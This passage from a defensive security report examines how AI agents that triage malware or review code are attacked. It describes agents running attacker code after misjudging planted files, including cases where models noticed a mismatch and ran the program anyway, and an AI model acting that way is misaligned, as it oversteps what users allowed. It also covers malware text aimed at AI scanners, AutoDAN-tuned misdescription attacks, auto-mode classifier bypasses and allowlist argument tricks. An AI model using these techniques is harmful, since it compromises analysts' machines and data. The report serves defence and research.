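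An analysis tool can make the same mistake internally. Radare2 can print what it finds in a debug-symbol file (a companion file that records names from the original source code) as a list of commands for radare2 itself to run. *MAD Bugs*, by Calif, a security company that uses AI models to search for flaws, describes how names in such a file could add commands to that list. The developers fixed the flaw on the day Calif reported it by encoding the name. Two days later, Calif reported that the fix had missed a second name, printed four lines above the first. The model had found it by reading the patch and checking what else radare2 printed in the same way.

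Such flaws don't always last long enough to matter. OSV's *CVE-2026-41015* (2026) describes a command injection in radare2 through a debug-symbol name, but the vulnerable code existed for less than a week between two releases.

Settings files can also let hostile code run, because many programming tools read their configuration from the folder they are examining. This is convenient for developers working on their own code but dangerous for an analyst examining a stranger's. If the settings can name an extension for the tool to load, whoever supplied the folder can run a program on the analyst's machine. The tool is working as documented, so there is no bug to patch.

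### CodeRabbit

CodeRabbit is a service that uses an AI model to review proposed changes to software. It can also run dozens of conventional code checkers. In January 2025, a researcher at the security company Kudelski Security used one of these checkers to run his own code on CodeRabbit's production servers. The service resembles a malware-analysis pipeline in that a stranger submits files, software picks tools to suit them, and a model comments on the result.

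*How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) explains that the service chose its checkers partly by the file types in a change. It ran RuboCop on Ruby code and passed it any RuboCop settings file found in the repository. Those settings can name an extension, which RuboCop loads and executes. Amiet submitted a change containing a settings file and an extension, and RuboCop ran the extension.

CodeRabbit had an isolated environment for such tools, but RuboCop was running outside it. RuboCop had inherited the service's environment variables, which are named values a program receives from whatever started it. They included keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, a database password, and the private key CodeRabbit used to identify itself to GitHub. Because customers had given CodeRabbit permission to change their code, Amiet estimated that the GitHub key gave write access to about a million repositories.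 He tried it on only a couple of installations, to confirm that it worked.

The AI reviewer examined Amiet's change and correctly warned of a critical security risk in a comment, while the extension it was warning about ran on CodeRabbit's own server. A better model would have made no difference, because the comment had no influence on whether RuboCop ran.

CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) agrees with this account. The company confirmed the flaw and disabled RuboCop within an hour of receiving the report, replaced the exposed keys within three hours, and moved RuboCop into the isolated environment within twelve. An audit found no other tool running outside that environment, and the company found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data. This response depended on the researcher reporting the flaw instead of exploiting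 it.

Amiet thinks it is nearly impossible to stop every such tool from running a stranger's code, because each new tool and each update may add another way to run it. He recommends assuming that it will happen and running the tools in an isolated environment that contains nothing worth stealing. CodeRabbit now does roughly this. Its *Our security posture how we safeguard your repositories* describes a fresh sandbox for each review, which holds one short-lived credential for the repository under review and can't reach the company's internal network.

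### Recent flaws in decompilers

Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260515104* (2026), a bulletin from May, lists nine flaws in Ghidra, the decompiler behind many malware-analysis agents. The table includes four of them that a submitted file can trigger, and an earlier one from AHA!'s *CVE-2026-4946* (2026). For two of the nine, OSV's *CVE-2026-49497* (2026) and the security company ZeroPath give the version that contains the fix.

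| What the attacker supplies | Possible result | What sets it off | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program crafted to confuse the decompiler | Corrupted memory or a crash | Decompiling it, including in unattended runs | Vendor's update |
| A macOS program with a malformed table of exported functions | Ghidra uses up its resources and stops | Opening it, with or without the graphical interface | Vendor's update |
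| A Linux program with a crafted name for its debug-information file | Ghidra looks outside the proper folder, and its log may disclose information | Automatic analysis | Version 12.1 |
| A macOS program containing text in the form of a Ghidra annotation | A command runs on the analyst's computer | The analyst clicks a label | Version 12.0.3 |
| A Ghidra project file that points to the attacker's server | The attacker's code runs | Opening the project | Version 12.1 |

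The annotation flaw in Ghidra is a promotion in Santos-Grueiro's sense, and it involved no language model. Ghidra lets analysts write comments containing a link that runs a command, on the assumption that they trust their own comments. It also creates comments automatically from text it finds in a program, and it treated both kinds the same way. Text from the sample could therefore appear as a harmless-looking label that ran the attacker's command when clicked. AHA! points out that an attacker might make a file look suspicious on purpose so that an analyst would open it.

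An agent that works through GhidraMCP is probably safe from this attack because it reads text and doesn't click labels. An analyst who later opens the same project to check the agent's findings is still at risk if Ghidra is out of date.

The official descriptions of all these Ghidra flaws say that exploiting them requires user interaction, which usually lowers a flaw's severity score. The interaction is opening a file or asking Ghidra to decompile it, and an agent routinely does both on every sample with nobody watching. The bulletin notes that unattended runs can trigger the decompiler's memory error. It also warns that an automated service may send Ghidra's log back to whoever submitted the file, which would let an attacker see the result of exploiting the debug-file flaw. Security teams that run agents should therefore not count the user interaction requirement as protection when the agent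 performs that interaction anyway.

Calif also reported flaws in IDA Pro and in Binary Ninja Sidekick, an AI assistant for another commercial decompiler, that would let an attacker run code when an analyst opened a file someone had sent. Outsiders could not check these two claims because Calif was withholding the details while the makers prepared fixes. Calif found all the flaws it reported with Claude or OpenAI's Codex. In *Using IDA to Find Bugs in IDA (with Claude)*, Claude examined IDA Pro through an MCP server for IDA Pro itself.

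A model that can reverse-engineer malware can also reverse-engineer the tools used to analyze it. Tool makers will probably receive many more bug reports as a result, but attackers will be able to use such models to search the same code for flaws. These advisories cover decompilers, reverse-engineering toolkits and MCP servers, so they can't be used to judge how secure stand-alone unpackers or script deobfuscators are now.

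### What an agent adds

An analyst who opens malware in a vulnerable tool runs the same risk as an agent that does. But an agent opens more files with more tools, and the sample has more influence over which files and tools it uses.

The choice of tools is automatic and depends on the file. REMnux's analyze_file runs about 16 tools on a typical Windows program, and an attacker needs a flaw in only one of them. If, for illustration, each tool had an independent 1% chance of containing a flaw the attacker could use, the chance that at least one of the 16 had such a flaw would be 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. The figure could be lower because many tools share libraries such as libbfd and so aren't independent, but a flaw in a shared library would expose several tools at once. The attacker can also influence which tools run. CodeRabbit ran RuboCop because Amiet's change contained Ruby files, and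 an attacker who knows of a flaw in an old unpacker can make the sample look like something that unpacker handles.

Symantec's engine is a precedent for this. By default, it automatically adjusted how thoroughly it examined each file, and the PowerPoint flaw was in code used only for its most aggressive checks. Ormandy at first thought the flaw would affect few customers, but then found that certain features in a file turned those checks on automatically.

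Agents also persist after a failure. When a tool crashes, a person may wonder whether the file was built to crash it, but an agent is likely to try the next tool unless instructed otherwise, since much of its usefulness comes from working around errors. In the REMnux session with the trojanized Chrome installer, trying two unpackers and then an emulator was good analysis, but it also exposed three programs to the same hostile file. A crash may be the only visible trace of a failed exploit, so a harness should record it as a finding about the sample as well as a reason to retry.

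Malware often has several layers, as the invoice script does, and the agent will keep unpacking them. Each layer is a new file whose contents and format the attacker chose, and the agent passes it to a new set of tools. The mail filter may have checked the outer script for malformed structures, but it did not check the inner layers. An attacker who wants to reach a rarely used parser can put a file for that parser two or three layers down.

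The concern about retries and repeated unpacking is inferred from how agents and these tools work, since none of the advisories documents an attack that depended on either. The danger of keeping credentials near the tools is much better established, because CodeRabbit is a real example. An agent needs a key for its model provider, and often others for case records, threat-intelligence services or cloud storage. If the harness starts the unpacker as an ordinary child process, the unpacker inherits the harness's environment variables, including any keys, as RuboCop did.

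An agent in a disposable virtual machine is a poorer target than an analyst who runs `strings` on a work laptop, and it will follow a rule about where to open files more consistently if the harness enforces it. In the invoice case, the agent has such a machine but can also write to the company's case records. If the key for those records is stored in the virtual machine, a bug in the unpacker is enough to give the malware's author access to them, and the author could mark the invoice as harmless before the model reads any of it.

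## How does text inside a sample mislead the agent?

Text in a sample can only influence what the model writes next, which may be its verdict on the sample, whereas a bug in an unpacker can give an attacker control of a program. The lines of English addressed to an AI analyst in the invoice script are an example of such text.

### From source code to prompt

A compiler discards comments and may also drop text the program never uses. In their experiment with Ghidra, Crawford and colleagues prevented this by giving their text a nominal role in the program's logic. The compiler then had to keep the text in the finished file, because removing it might have changed what the program did. Tools that are all working correctly then pass the text from the file into the prompt, beside the analyst's instructions.

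Scripts don't need to be compiled, so their comments stay in the file and reach any model that receives it as text. Because an interpreter skips comments, a malware author can write one of almost any length for the model without breaking the malware. A deobfuscator may remove comments when it rewrites a script, but an agent is likely to look at the start of the original file, including any comments there, before choosing a tool.

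Malware authors usually try to hide the text in their programs, but they can't fully hide a message meant for an AI agent. The agent has to be able to read the message, so anyone who searches the file can read it too.

### What the attacker wants

The simplest aim is a false verdict of "harmless", which would release the invoice script to the clerk.

An attacker may also want the agent to abandon the analysis. The text might lead the model to refuse to continue, or to stop as if its tools had failed. The harness then determines what happens to the sample. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) warns that a pipeline which treats a missing verdict as a pass will let the malware through, just as it would after a false verdict. If a company's mail filter holds every message without a verdict, the attacker causes only a delay and extra work for the analyst on duty.

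The attacker may instead want the agent to misdescribe what the program does. A false description often leads the agent to judge the program harmless, but it can do damage even when the verdict is right. Suppose the agent correctly calls the invoice program malicious but describes it as adware that changes the browser's home page. The security team would delete the email, but it wouldn't search for the web address that receives the stolen passwords or tell anyone who had already opened the script to change their passwords.

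### Skynet

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files with many antivirus engines. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that the program, which its author apparently named Skynet, contained text telling a model to abandon its instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point tested the text on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored it and continued the analysis.

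The program seemed unfinished. It looked for signs of a virtual machine and tried to read a private key for remote logins, but it printed the data it collected instead of sending it. Check Point Research could only guess at the author's motive, suggesting practical interest, curiosity or a personal statement. The company thought the text was probably far from working. It still expected such attempts to become more common and more sophisticated, because sandboxes had led to hundreds of techniques for evading them.

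The test covered only two models in one set-up, and both are now old. It shows that a crude command failed in 2025, but it is poor evidence about text that an attacker has refined against the target model.

### Hades and Shai-Hulud

By June 2026, working malware contained text aimed at AI analysts. Shai-Hulud is a family of malware that steals software developers' credentials and has used them to publish infected versions of their packages, the reusable code that other programmers download from public registries, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. The group behind it, which calls itself TeamPCP, released the source code on 12 May 2026, so other people may have written later versions. Zscaler's timeline shows no attempt to evade AI scanners before 8 June, when a branch called Hades appeared on PyPI.

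The main JavaScript file in the Hades worm opens with a long comment. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes it as a mix of fake system instructions and material that violates AI companies' policies. According to SC Media, the text asks for help making biological and nuclear weapons. The request is intended to trigger a refusal before the analysis reaches the malicious code directly below the comment. Socket considers this a practical trick against pipelines that give the start of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted. It notes that pattern matching, deobfuscation and other conventional methods still work.

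StepSecurity (2026) instead interpreted the comment as an instruction to ignore the code and report the package as verified and clean, and Zscaler adopted this interpretation. Socket and StepSecurity both list version 0.8.101 of the machine-learning package ensmallen among the infected releases, so they probably examined the same comment or close variants of it. A single comment could also serve both purposes.

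Neither company reports testing the comment on a model. Socket shows its AI scanner flagging another package from the campaign, but that package didn't include the JavaScript file with the comment, so the result is not evidence that the scanner works when the comment is present.

The best available test comes from a researcher at the security company JFrog. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, examined a Shai-Hulud sample from npm that began with text resembling a request about classified weapons documents. He gave the same file to several models through their chatbots, through the programming interfaces that automated scanners use, through the coding agent Claude Code, and on a local machine:

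- Claude's safety filter blocked the analysis every time, however he supplied the file.
- Gemini's filter blocked it through the programming interface, but the Gemini chatbot identified the malware.
- ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the hidden code.

In the blocked cases, Cohen saw the model begin a correct analysis, noting the suspicious code and even the planted text, before the filter replaced everything with a refusal. A model better at recognising malware would therefore not have helped. Cohen argues that moving the text to the end of the file wouldn't have helped either when a scanner submits the whole file at once, because the filter judges all the input together.

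Cohen doesn't report a control, such as the same malware with the planted text removed, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from that text. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a refusal from late May, before the first such text in Zscaler's timeline. The newsletter's author asked Claude Code to help trace how a Shai-Hulud sample stole credentials, and it declined, pointing to Anthropic's usage policy and its Cyber Verification Program. The malware itself or the wording of the request may have been enough to trigger the filter without any planted text. The same doubt applies to a test by a user on X, whose chat with Anthropic's Fable model paused on the Hades file. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* calls that test unscientific.

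The harness has to handle a refusal, whatever triggers it. Cohen and Zscaler both advise never counting a refusal as a pass, and Cohen would send the file to static analysis, a sandbox or a person. The npm sample had obvious warning signs detectable without a model. For example, it ran code during installation, although the package supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe code and don't need to run.

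### A refusal string of uncertain origin

Until this spring, a much shorter text could stop Claude. Anthropic had published a string that made its models refuse, so that developers could test how their software handled refusals. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service* explains that anyone who could get this string into a prompt could trigger the refusal. If the harness kept the string in the session's history, every later request failed too. Anthropic had changed this behaviour by May 2026.

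SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) lists the string as part of the leaked Shai-Hulud code, but the evidence for this is weak. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* reports finding it next to a copy of the leaked code in the GitHub account of a possible associate of TeamPCP. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) analyzes the leaked code itself, but its section on evasion describes only a check that stops the malware on Russian-language systems. The string may have protected a GitHub page rather than the malware, although Dataminr (2026) attributes the use of refusal strings to TeamPCP's own operations. Either way, the string would no longer stop an up-to-date Claude agent.

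### Gaslight and its false errors

SentinelLABS's report mainly describes a macOS backdoor that was found in June 2026 in a file uploaded to VirusTotal the previous month. The backdoor gives its operator a remote shell and includes a script that steals browser data and a copy of the macOS password store. SentinelLABS attributes it with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea.

The program contains a 3.5-kilobyte passage with 38 fabricated system messages about expired tokens, insufficient memory, a full disk and repeated failures. Some warn of security problems in the analysis itself. The passage imitates the markers that a harness might use to separate a sample from its instructions, so a model may treat the messages as coming from the harness. SentinelLABS believes the aim is to make an agent abort, shorten or refuse the analysis.

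An agent has to take real errors seriously, and if the disk is full, stopping is often sensible. Text in a sample can exploit this by imitating such an error, without giving the model a command. If the model treats the error as real, its own reasoning may lead it to stop, and a filter that searches only for commands could miss the text. Ye and colleagues found that models infer who is speaking largely from how text sounds, which suggests that imitating a harness could work. But the harness, unlike the model, can check whether the disk is actually full.

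SentinelLABS inferred the purpose of the messages from their content and did not report testing them against an agent. No static engine on VirusTotal detected the file when SentinelLABS published its findings, but this doesn't show that the messages worked, because those engines may never have passed the file to a language model. SentinelLABS also contrasts Gaslight's 38 messages with the single block of text in earlier cases. The larger number makes Gaslight more elaborate, but no measurement shows that it is more effective.

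### Making an agent describe the wrong program

Crawford and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School tested whether text planted in a program could make an agent describe the program falsely. Each of their four programs contained text meant to make the agent report something other than what the program did.

The planted text imitated part of the agent's own session. It included what looked like a decompiler result for a different program, along with sentences calling the real output faulty. Crawford and colleagues took the idea from a demonstration in which a model treated a made-up transcript as an accurate record of its conversation. The harness could trace the whole passage to one string in the sample, but the model had only the text itself to distinguish tool output from session history.

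To find effective wording, the researchers adapted AutoDAN, an automated method for getting models to ignore their safety rules. It scores each candidate text by the probability

P(t_1 … t_k | q_1 … q_n)

that the model will produce a desired response of k tokens, t_1 to t_k, when given an input of n tokens, q_1 to q_n. The method keeps the candidates with the best scores, combines parts of them, replaces some words with synonyms and scores the results again. It stops when the model's answer meets a set condition. For the first program, the answer had to mention the false behaviour and leave out the real one.

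The researchers tuned the text on the small model Qwen3-8B. They then gave the same programs to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI about 15 times as large, without tuning the text again. Both models gave the false description for all four programs.

| What the program did | What both models reported |
|---|---|
| Printed a short greeting | It prints the first ten Fibonacci numbers |
| Checked for a particular file and created it if it was missing | It adds two numbers that the user enters |
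| Added two fixed numbers and compared the sum with 10 | It compares two temperatures and comments on the weather |
| Calculated a factorial | It averages a list of numbers |

The first two programs had one function each, and the other two had a main function and one more. For these, the researchers reused wording that had worked on the simpler programs. The success on GPT-OSS-120B is more worrying than the success on Qwen3-8B because it suggests an attacker may not need to know which model a defender uses.

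GPT-OSS-120B also had evidence that should have cast doubt on its conclusions. It called another tool that listed the text each program prints, and for the first program the list included the real greeting. The model reported the greeting but didn't account for it in its conclusion. In one of the two-function programs, it explained the leftover text as reused old code. The programs never printed the planted passage, so it wasn't on these lists and the reports didn't reveal it to readers.

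The attack succeeded in all eight combinations of program and model, but this doesn't establish a success rate. Crawford and colleagues don't report how often each combination succeeded over repeated runs, and a model can give different answers to the same input. They also chose programs for which they had already found wording that worked on Qwen3-8B or could reuse such wording.

The programs were tiny, and none was malicious. Real malware can have hundreds of functions, and code that steals passwords may be harder to explain away than a greeting. The method also takes more work as programs grow, because the researchers had to plant text in each function and make the real program's structure match the false one's. An attacker could instead plant a single instruction in the main function for the agent to stop there, but the researchers expected this to be less reliable because the agent might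 look at other functions anyway. A very simple description of a large file would also look odd to a person.

Part of the difficulty comes from Ghidra's decompiler, which cuts off any string longer than 2,048 characters. When the planted text exceeded this limit, the attack failed, and the model might notice it. The limit kept the false programs short, but it isn't a dependable defence. Gaslight's passage exceeds the limit, so the decompiler would probably show only part of it if the program stores it as one string, but a separate tool that lists strings could still give the agent the rest.

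It is also unclear how well the result carries over to the models that security companies use. Crawford and colleagues didn't test any leading commercial model, and say that someone should. In a test reported by Mellafe Zuvic, flagship models resisted injected text better than cheaper ones, so Qwen3-8B may be unusually easy to fool. A commercial model would also be harder to tune an attack against, because AutoDAN needs probabilities that are easiest to get from a model running on the attacker's own computer.

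The researchers acknowledge that a human analyst who opened any of the four programs in Ghidra would easily notice a long passage of English with no real purpose. They designed the attack for pipelines in which nobody reads the decompiled code. Security teams can defeat it by having a person check every file, but then they lose most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

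## How can a security review end in the agent running malware?

The text that Crawford and colleagues planted changed only what their agents reported, but an agent with a shell can also run malware. If the model misclassifies a program inside the sample as a harmless tool that would help with the review, it may run that program, giving the attacker's code all the access the agent has. This doesn't require a bug in an unpacker, because the model generates the command and the harness executes it like any other.

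### From a wrong belief to a command

The attacker needs an agent that can run commands, a task that seems to call for running something, and a file in the sample that looks like the right thing to run. An ordinary security review is often such a task, because reviewers usually build the software project, run its tests and start its developers' checking tools, as its documentation explains. An agent that ignored the documentation would do the job badly. A project's advice to run a script is nearly always honest, and the attacker only has to write similar advice about a script that starts malware.

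A filter that searches for hostile commands has little to find in such advice, because the advice isn't addressed to a model and doesn't ask anyone to ignore instructions or hide a result. The model's training to resist injected orders may not help either, because running the script appears to be part of what the user asked for.

NVIDIA presented an early example at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, from its tests of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent's safeguards blocked a command planted in a bug report. But the agent installed a malicious Python package from a proposed code change, and code hidden in the package ran during installation. Developers often install packages, so the step looked routine. NVIDIA blames the combination of models built to be helpful and agents that run with less and less supervision.

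### Friendly Fire

On 8 July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published an attack called Friendly Fire that turns a security review against the reviewer. They added a few files to a copy of geopy, a free Python library for looking up map coordinates, then gave coding agents a one-line request to security-test the copy. The agents ran on Linux as installed, with no plug-ins, MCP servers or custom settings files.

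| Product | Versions tested | Models | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198 and 2.1.199 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Auto mode |
| Codex | 0.142.4 | GPT-5.5 | Auto-review |

These are only the versions the researchers tried, as The Hacker News points out, and other versions may be just as vulnerable.

The autonomous modes exist because people get tired of approving commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that users who wanted fewer interruptions previously had to either use a sandbox, which needs configuring for each new capability, or turn off all permission prompts, which is unsafe in most situations. In auto mode, an AI classifier checks each command and allows it if it seems safe. Codex's auto-review similarly decides whether to approve requests that would otherwise wait for a person.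 Both modes were optional in July, but they suit anyone who wants to leave a long review running unattended.

Milanov and Khlaaf had to give the agent a reason to run their program and make the program look safe. They added a script that started the program, and the documentation described the script as a routine security check. They also added harmless source code from which the program appeared to have been built. They had noticed that Claude Code often inspects a program's machine code before running it, so they made the program resemble the source code closely enough to pass that inspection. Nothing in geopy used the program, which left less for the agent's safeguards or conventional scanners to detect.

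The agents read the documentation, examined the script and the program, judged them safe, and ran them without asking the user. In some runs, the agent skipped the script and started the program directly. Either way, the researchers' code ran on the machine. The researchers had designed the files for Sonnet 4.6, but they worked unchanged on the other three models.

The agents checked the program before running it, but they compared it with source code from the same unknown supplier. The supplier could have made the two match, so a match is not independent evidence about the program. This is an example of what Santos-Grueiro calls evidence confusion. Rebuilding the program from the source code and comparing the result with the supplied version would be a stronger test, although builds often differ even when nobody has tampered with them.

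Putting the misleading text in the documentation also mattered. Several earlier attacks on coding agents used settings files, and Milanov and Khlaaf count three patches from Anthropic in six months for attacks of that kind. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it acts on settings files there, but documentation doesn't trigger that question because it isn't supposed to control anything.

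Claude Code does catch cruder attempts. The maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java, planted instructions for AI agents to delete code. According to AI Now, Claude Code detected the instructions and stopped, but some other agents did not.

### Noticing the mismatch and running the program anyway

In some runs, the models noticed that something was wrong but ran the program anyway. Sonnet 5 recognised that the program and its supposed source code were not part of the official geopy library, and Opus 4.8 recognised that the program did not match the source code.

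AI Now doesn't report how the models reasoned at that point. Because a reviewer's job is to collect oddities, the model may have treated the mismatch as another one to report and moved on to the next step. A suspicion that appears only in the model's text can't stop a command. The warning from CodeRabbit's AI reviewer couldn't stop the code from running either, although in that case the model hadn't asked to run it.

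Milanov and Khlaaf also asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether they saw any prompt injection in geopy's source code, and neither found any. The researchers acknowledge that the answer depends on the model, the context and the wording of the question. The question itself may also have been wrong, since the documentation contained no overt order to detect. Asking which programs in the folder were missing from the official release might have worked better, and ordinary software can check that without a model.

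The Hacker News suggests watching for agents that run a program or script only because a documentation file mentioned it. This warning sign is practical because it doesn't depend on recognising hostile wording.

### What the experiment leaves open

Milanov and Khlaaf say they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they don't say how many attempts they made or how many failed. So their results can't show which model is safest or how often a real review would go wrong. They also don't say whether Opus 4.8 ever stopped after noticing the mismatch.

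The published attack ends when the program first runs. It doesn't try to gain further privileges, spread to other machines or escape from a sandbox. Such an attack could still do harm, because a password stealer needs to run only once under an account that can read the passwords. The Hacker News reported no known use of the attack by criminals.

The setting also differs from malware triage. An agent reviewing a library normally assumes that its developers are honest but may have made mistakes. The agent examining the invoice script already knows that the file is suspicious, so a recommendation to run part of it should look absurd. The same deception would probably work less well in triage, but Milanov and Khlaaf didn't test this.

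The two settings overlap when an agent checks software packages for malware. Shai-Hulud spread through infected versions of genuine packages, in which most of the code and documentation is legitimate. Some companies automatically check each package update before installing it. Milanov and Khlaaf point out that an agent doing this check could set off the attack by examining the update.

AI Now argues that better models can't fix the problem, and advises against giving untrusted material to agents that can run arbitrary code. In ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*, Roey Eliyahu, chief executive of Salt Security, similarly thinks an attack that works unchanged on two companies' products must reflect how these agents are built. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees that a model update won't be enough, but disputes AI Now's doubts about using AI for defence. In Infosecurity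 Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he blames a common set-up in which one process, protected only by a classifier, reads untrusted data, runs commands and can reach sensitive systems.

The experiment better supports Mahammadli's narrower conclusion. It tested only agents that combined those powers, and the attack's success against four models can't prove that every future model will fail. Under either position, the model's own judgement can't be the only barrier between a hostile file and a shell.

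### Replies and later tests

Milanov and Khlaaf told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack, although it fell outside the scope of the companies' programmes for reporting security flaws. Neither company had answered ITPro's request for comment by the time its article came out, and neither appears to have replied publicly to Friendly Fire since.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced on 7 August that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would use auto mode from 14 August unless the user had chosen otherwise. The company argues that people who approve command after command stop reading them. It also says auto mode "does not eliminate risk", and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

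The announcement included a test in which an outside company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 indirect prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's auto-review. OpenAI had released a newer version of auto-review by the time Anthropic published these figures.

These results don't show that Friendly Fire has stopped working. The planted text reached the agents through web pages and tool results, and the attackers' aims included data theft, fraud and password phishing. Anthropic describes no case in which an agent reviewed a code repository and had to decide whether to run a program it found there. The latest Claude models also resisted almost every attack even with the safeguards turned off, so the test provides little evidence of what auto mode itself would stop.

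Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, using Opus 5 in auto mode, to run an attacker's code. His attack began with a request to summarise a web page. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that he tried three variants five times each, and that each succeeded three or four times. These are small samples of a specialist's attacks, and Rehberger calls them representative of a motivated attacker but not comprehensive.

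Claude refused to run a program from the website, but the attacker's code still ran. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) accepted a reader's point that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a malicious instruction. The attacker's files had changed the model's working environment so that an ordinary step had a harmful effect. In a few runs, Claude noticed the intrusion and tried to stop the attacker's program, but auto mode blocked the command.

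Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which told him the product was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called auto mode a convenience feature with "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". This statement is the closest thing to an official position on this kind of attack, although it is second-hand and concerns a different test.

For malware analysts, Rehberger's result means a rule against running the sample isn't enough. An agent may obey the rule and still run its own code in a folder full of the attacker's files. In the invoice case, the agent wrote a few lines of Python to decode the hidden block. Running that code is safe only if nothing from the sample can affect how Python runs it.

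### Approved commands with dangerous arguments

A developer might try to prevent all this by giving the agent a short list of approved commands. The agent could search files, display them and inspect a project's history without asking, but would need permission for anything else. The attacker's program isn't on the list, so the agent apparently can't start it.

Approving commands by name often fails because many ordinary commands can start other programs. A command's arguments include the file it should work on and options that change its behaviour. Some search tools, for example, have an option to pass each file through a helper program first, so that they can search formats they don't support. If the harness checks only the command's name, whoever controls the arguments can use an approved command to start an unapproved one.

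The security company Trail of Bits found this weakness in three popular AI agents. Its *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) doesn't name the products because their makers were still working on fixes. RCE, or remote code execution, means that an attacker can run code on someone else's machine. In each case, a single prompt was enough to run code without the approval the product should have requested.

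One agent could run a project's unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works. The test command had an option to run the tests through another program, and the harness didn't restrict which program that could be. Even without that option, approving a test command for a stranger's project lets the stranger's code run, because the tests are part of the project.

Another agent had a shorter list of approved commands and a filter for options known to start programs. It was also supposed to ask before creating a file. The testers found two approved commands whose arguments the filter didn't cover, and used one to create a file and the other to run it.

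Instead of a general list of commands, the remaining agent used a facade, a separate wrapper for each tool that accepts a few values from the model and builds the command itself. The search wrapper put the model's search term straight into the command, and the search program interpreted a specially chosen term as an option. The model could trigger this while making what appeared to be an ordinary text search. Unlike the MCP server flaws described earlier, this one did not involve a shell.

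This last flaw is simple to fix. Many commands accept a marker meaning that everything after it is data, and the wrapper can insert the marker before any value from the model. The second agent's filter is harder to fix because common utilities have hundreds of options between them, and the developer would have to understand every one. Trail of Bits considers lists of "safe" commands fundamentally flawed without a sandbox. It rates facades as much better than lists, and sandboxing as better still.

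The testers typed their prompts directly into the agents. They say the same prompts also work when placed in code comments, repositories and logs, but they give no success rates for either method. The products have probably changed since October 2025. Relying on a list of familiar commands is still an easy mistake to make, because such a list looks cautious.

Users make a similar mistake in their own settings. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. It puts the share with rules for an interpreter such as Python at 43%. It considers these rules practically equivalent to allowing any command, since Python runs whatever code it receives. Auto mode ignores rules that broad, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

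### "Unpack sample 17"

The invoice case shows the difference between a narrow request and a general shell most clearly. Suppose the malware's author has altered the packed Windows program so that the usual unpacker fails, and included a second program that looks like an unpacker for that format.

An agent that can type any command may well run the utility, even if nothing it reads contains an instruction to do so. It needs to unpack the sample, the usual tool has failed, and a plausible substitute is in the same folder. The analyst may have told the agent not to run the sample, but the model could decide that the utility is a tool rather than part of the sample. If it does, the password stealer's author has code running on the analysis machine before the agent has worked out what the stealer does.

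Now suppose the agent can only make requests such as "unpack sample 17". The model chooses an operation from a fixed set and supplies a sample number. The harness finds the file, chooses the unpacker, writes the command with options that a developer selected in advance, and saves the result as sample 18. The model can't specify a program, a folder or an option. Even if it believes something false about the utility, it can only ask the harness to unpack it, and the unpacker will read the file as data.

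If the real unpacker fails on sample 17, the harness reports the failure, and the file goes to another approved tool or to the analyst on duty. The attacker has caused a delay and perhaps drawn attention to the file.

This arrangement doesn't remove the dangers of the unpacker itself, and the model can still misreport what it finds in sample 18. The harness also has to check that sample 17 belongs to this case. Otherwise, the model could open another customer's file by giving the wrong number.

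A narrow tool is also useful as a safeguard only if the agent has no general-purpose tool. On REMnux, for example, an agent with run_tool can run any command, even if analyze_file is well designed.

Restricting an agent to a fixed set of operations makes it less flexible. The agents in the invoice case and in the REMnux session with the information stealer both wrote their own Python code. Under this restriction, both would have stopped at that point unless a developer had foreseen the need. Malware authors invent new encodings all the time, so developers can't foresee them all, and adding an operation that runs Python would bring back most of the original danger.

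A security team can keep the narrow requests for routine work and send custom code to a separate disposable machine. That machine would hold only the decoder and the block of data it needs, with no network connection or credentials. The agent could still decode the invoice script's hidden block, and running the password stealer there by mistake would do little harm.

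## How can malware leave the analysis environment through the agent?

A successful unpacker produces live malware, such as the password stealer in the invoice case. The agent then has to report its findings to people who may need the extracted program, the web address or advice on cleaning up. Any of these can carry the attack out of the virtual machine even if the sandbox works, because the agent or a colleague moves them across the boundary as part of the job.

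### Extracted files, attachments and links

A shared folder is the simplest way to get results off the analysis machine. If the agent saves the stealer there, a double-click could run it on a computer that holds real passwords. Sometimes nobody has to open the file, because software that makes previews or indexes files for search will parse whatever appears in the folder, and it can have the same kinds of bugs as an unpacker.

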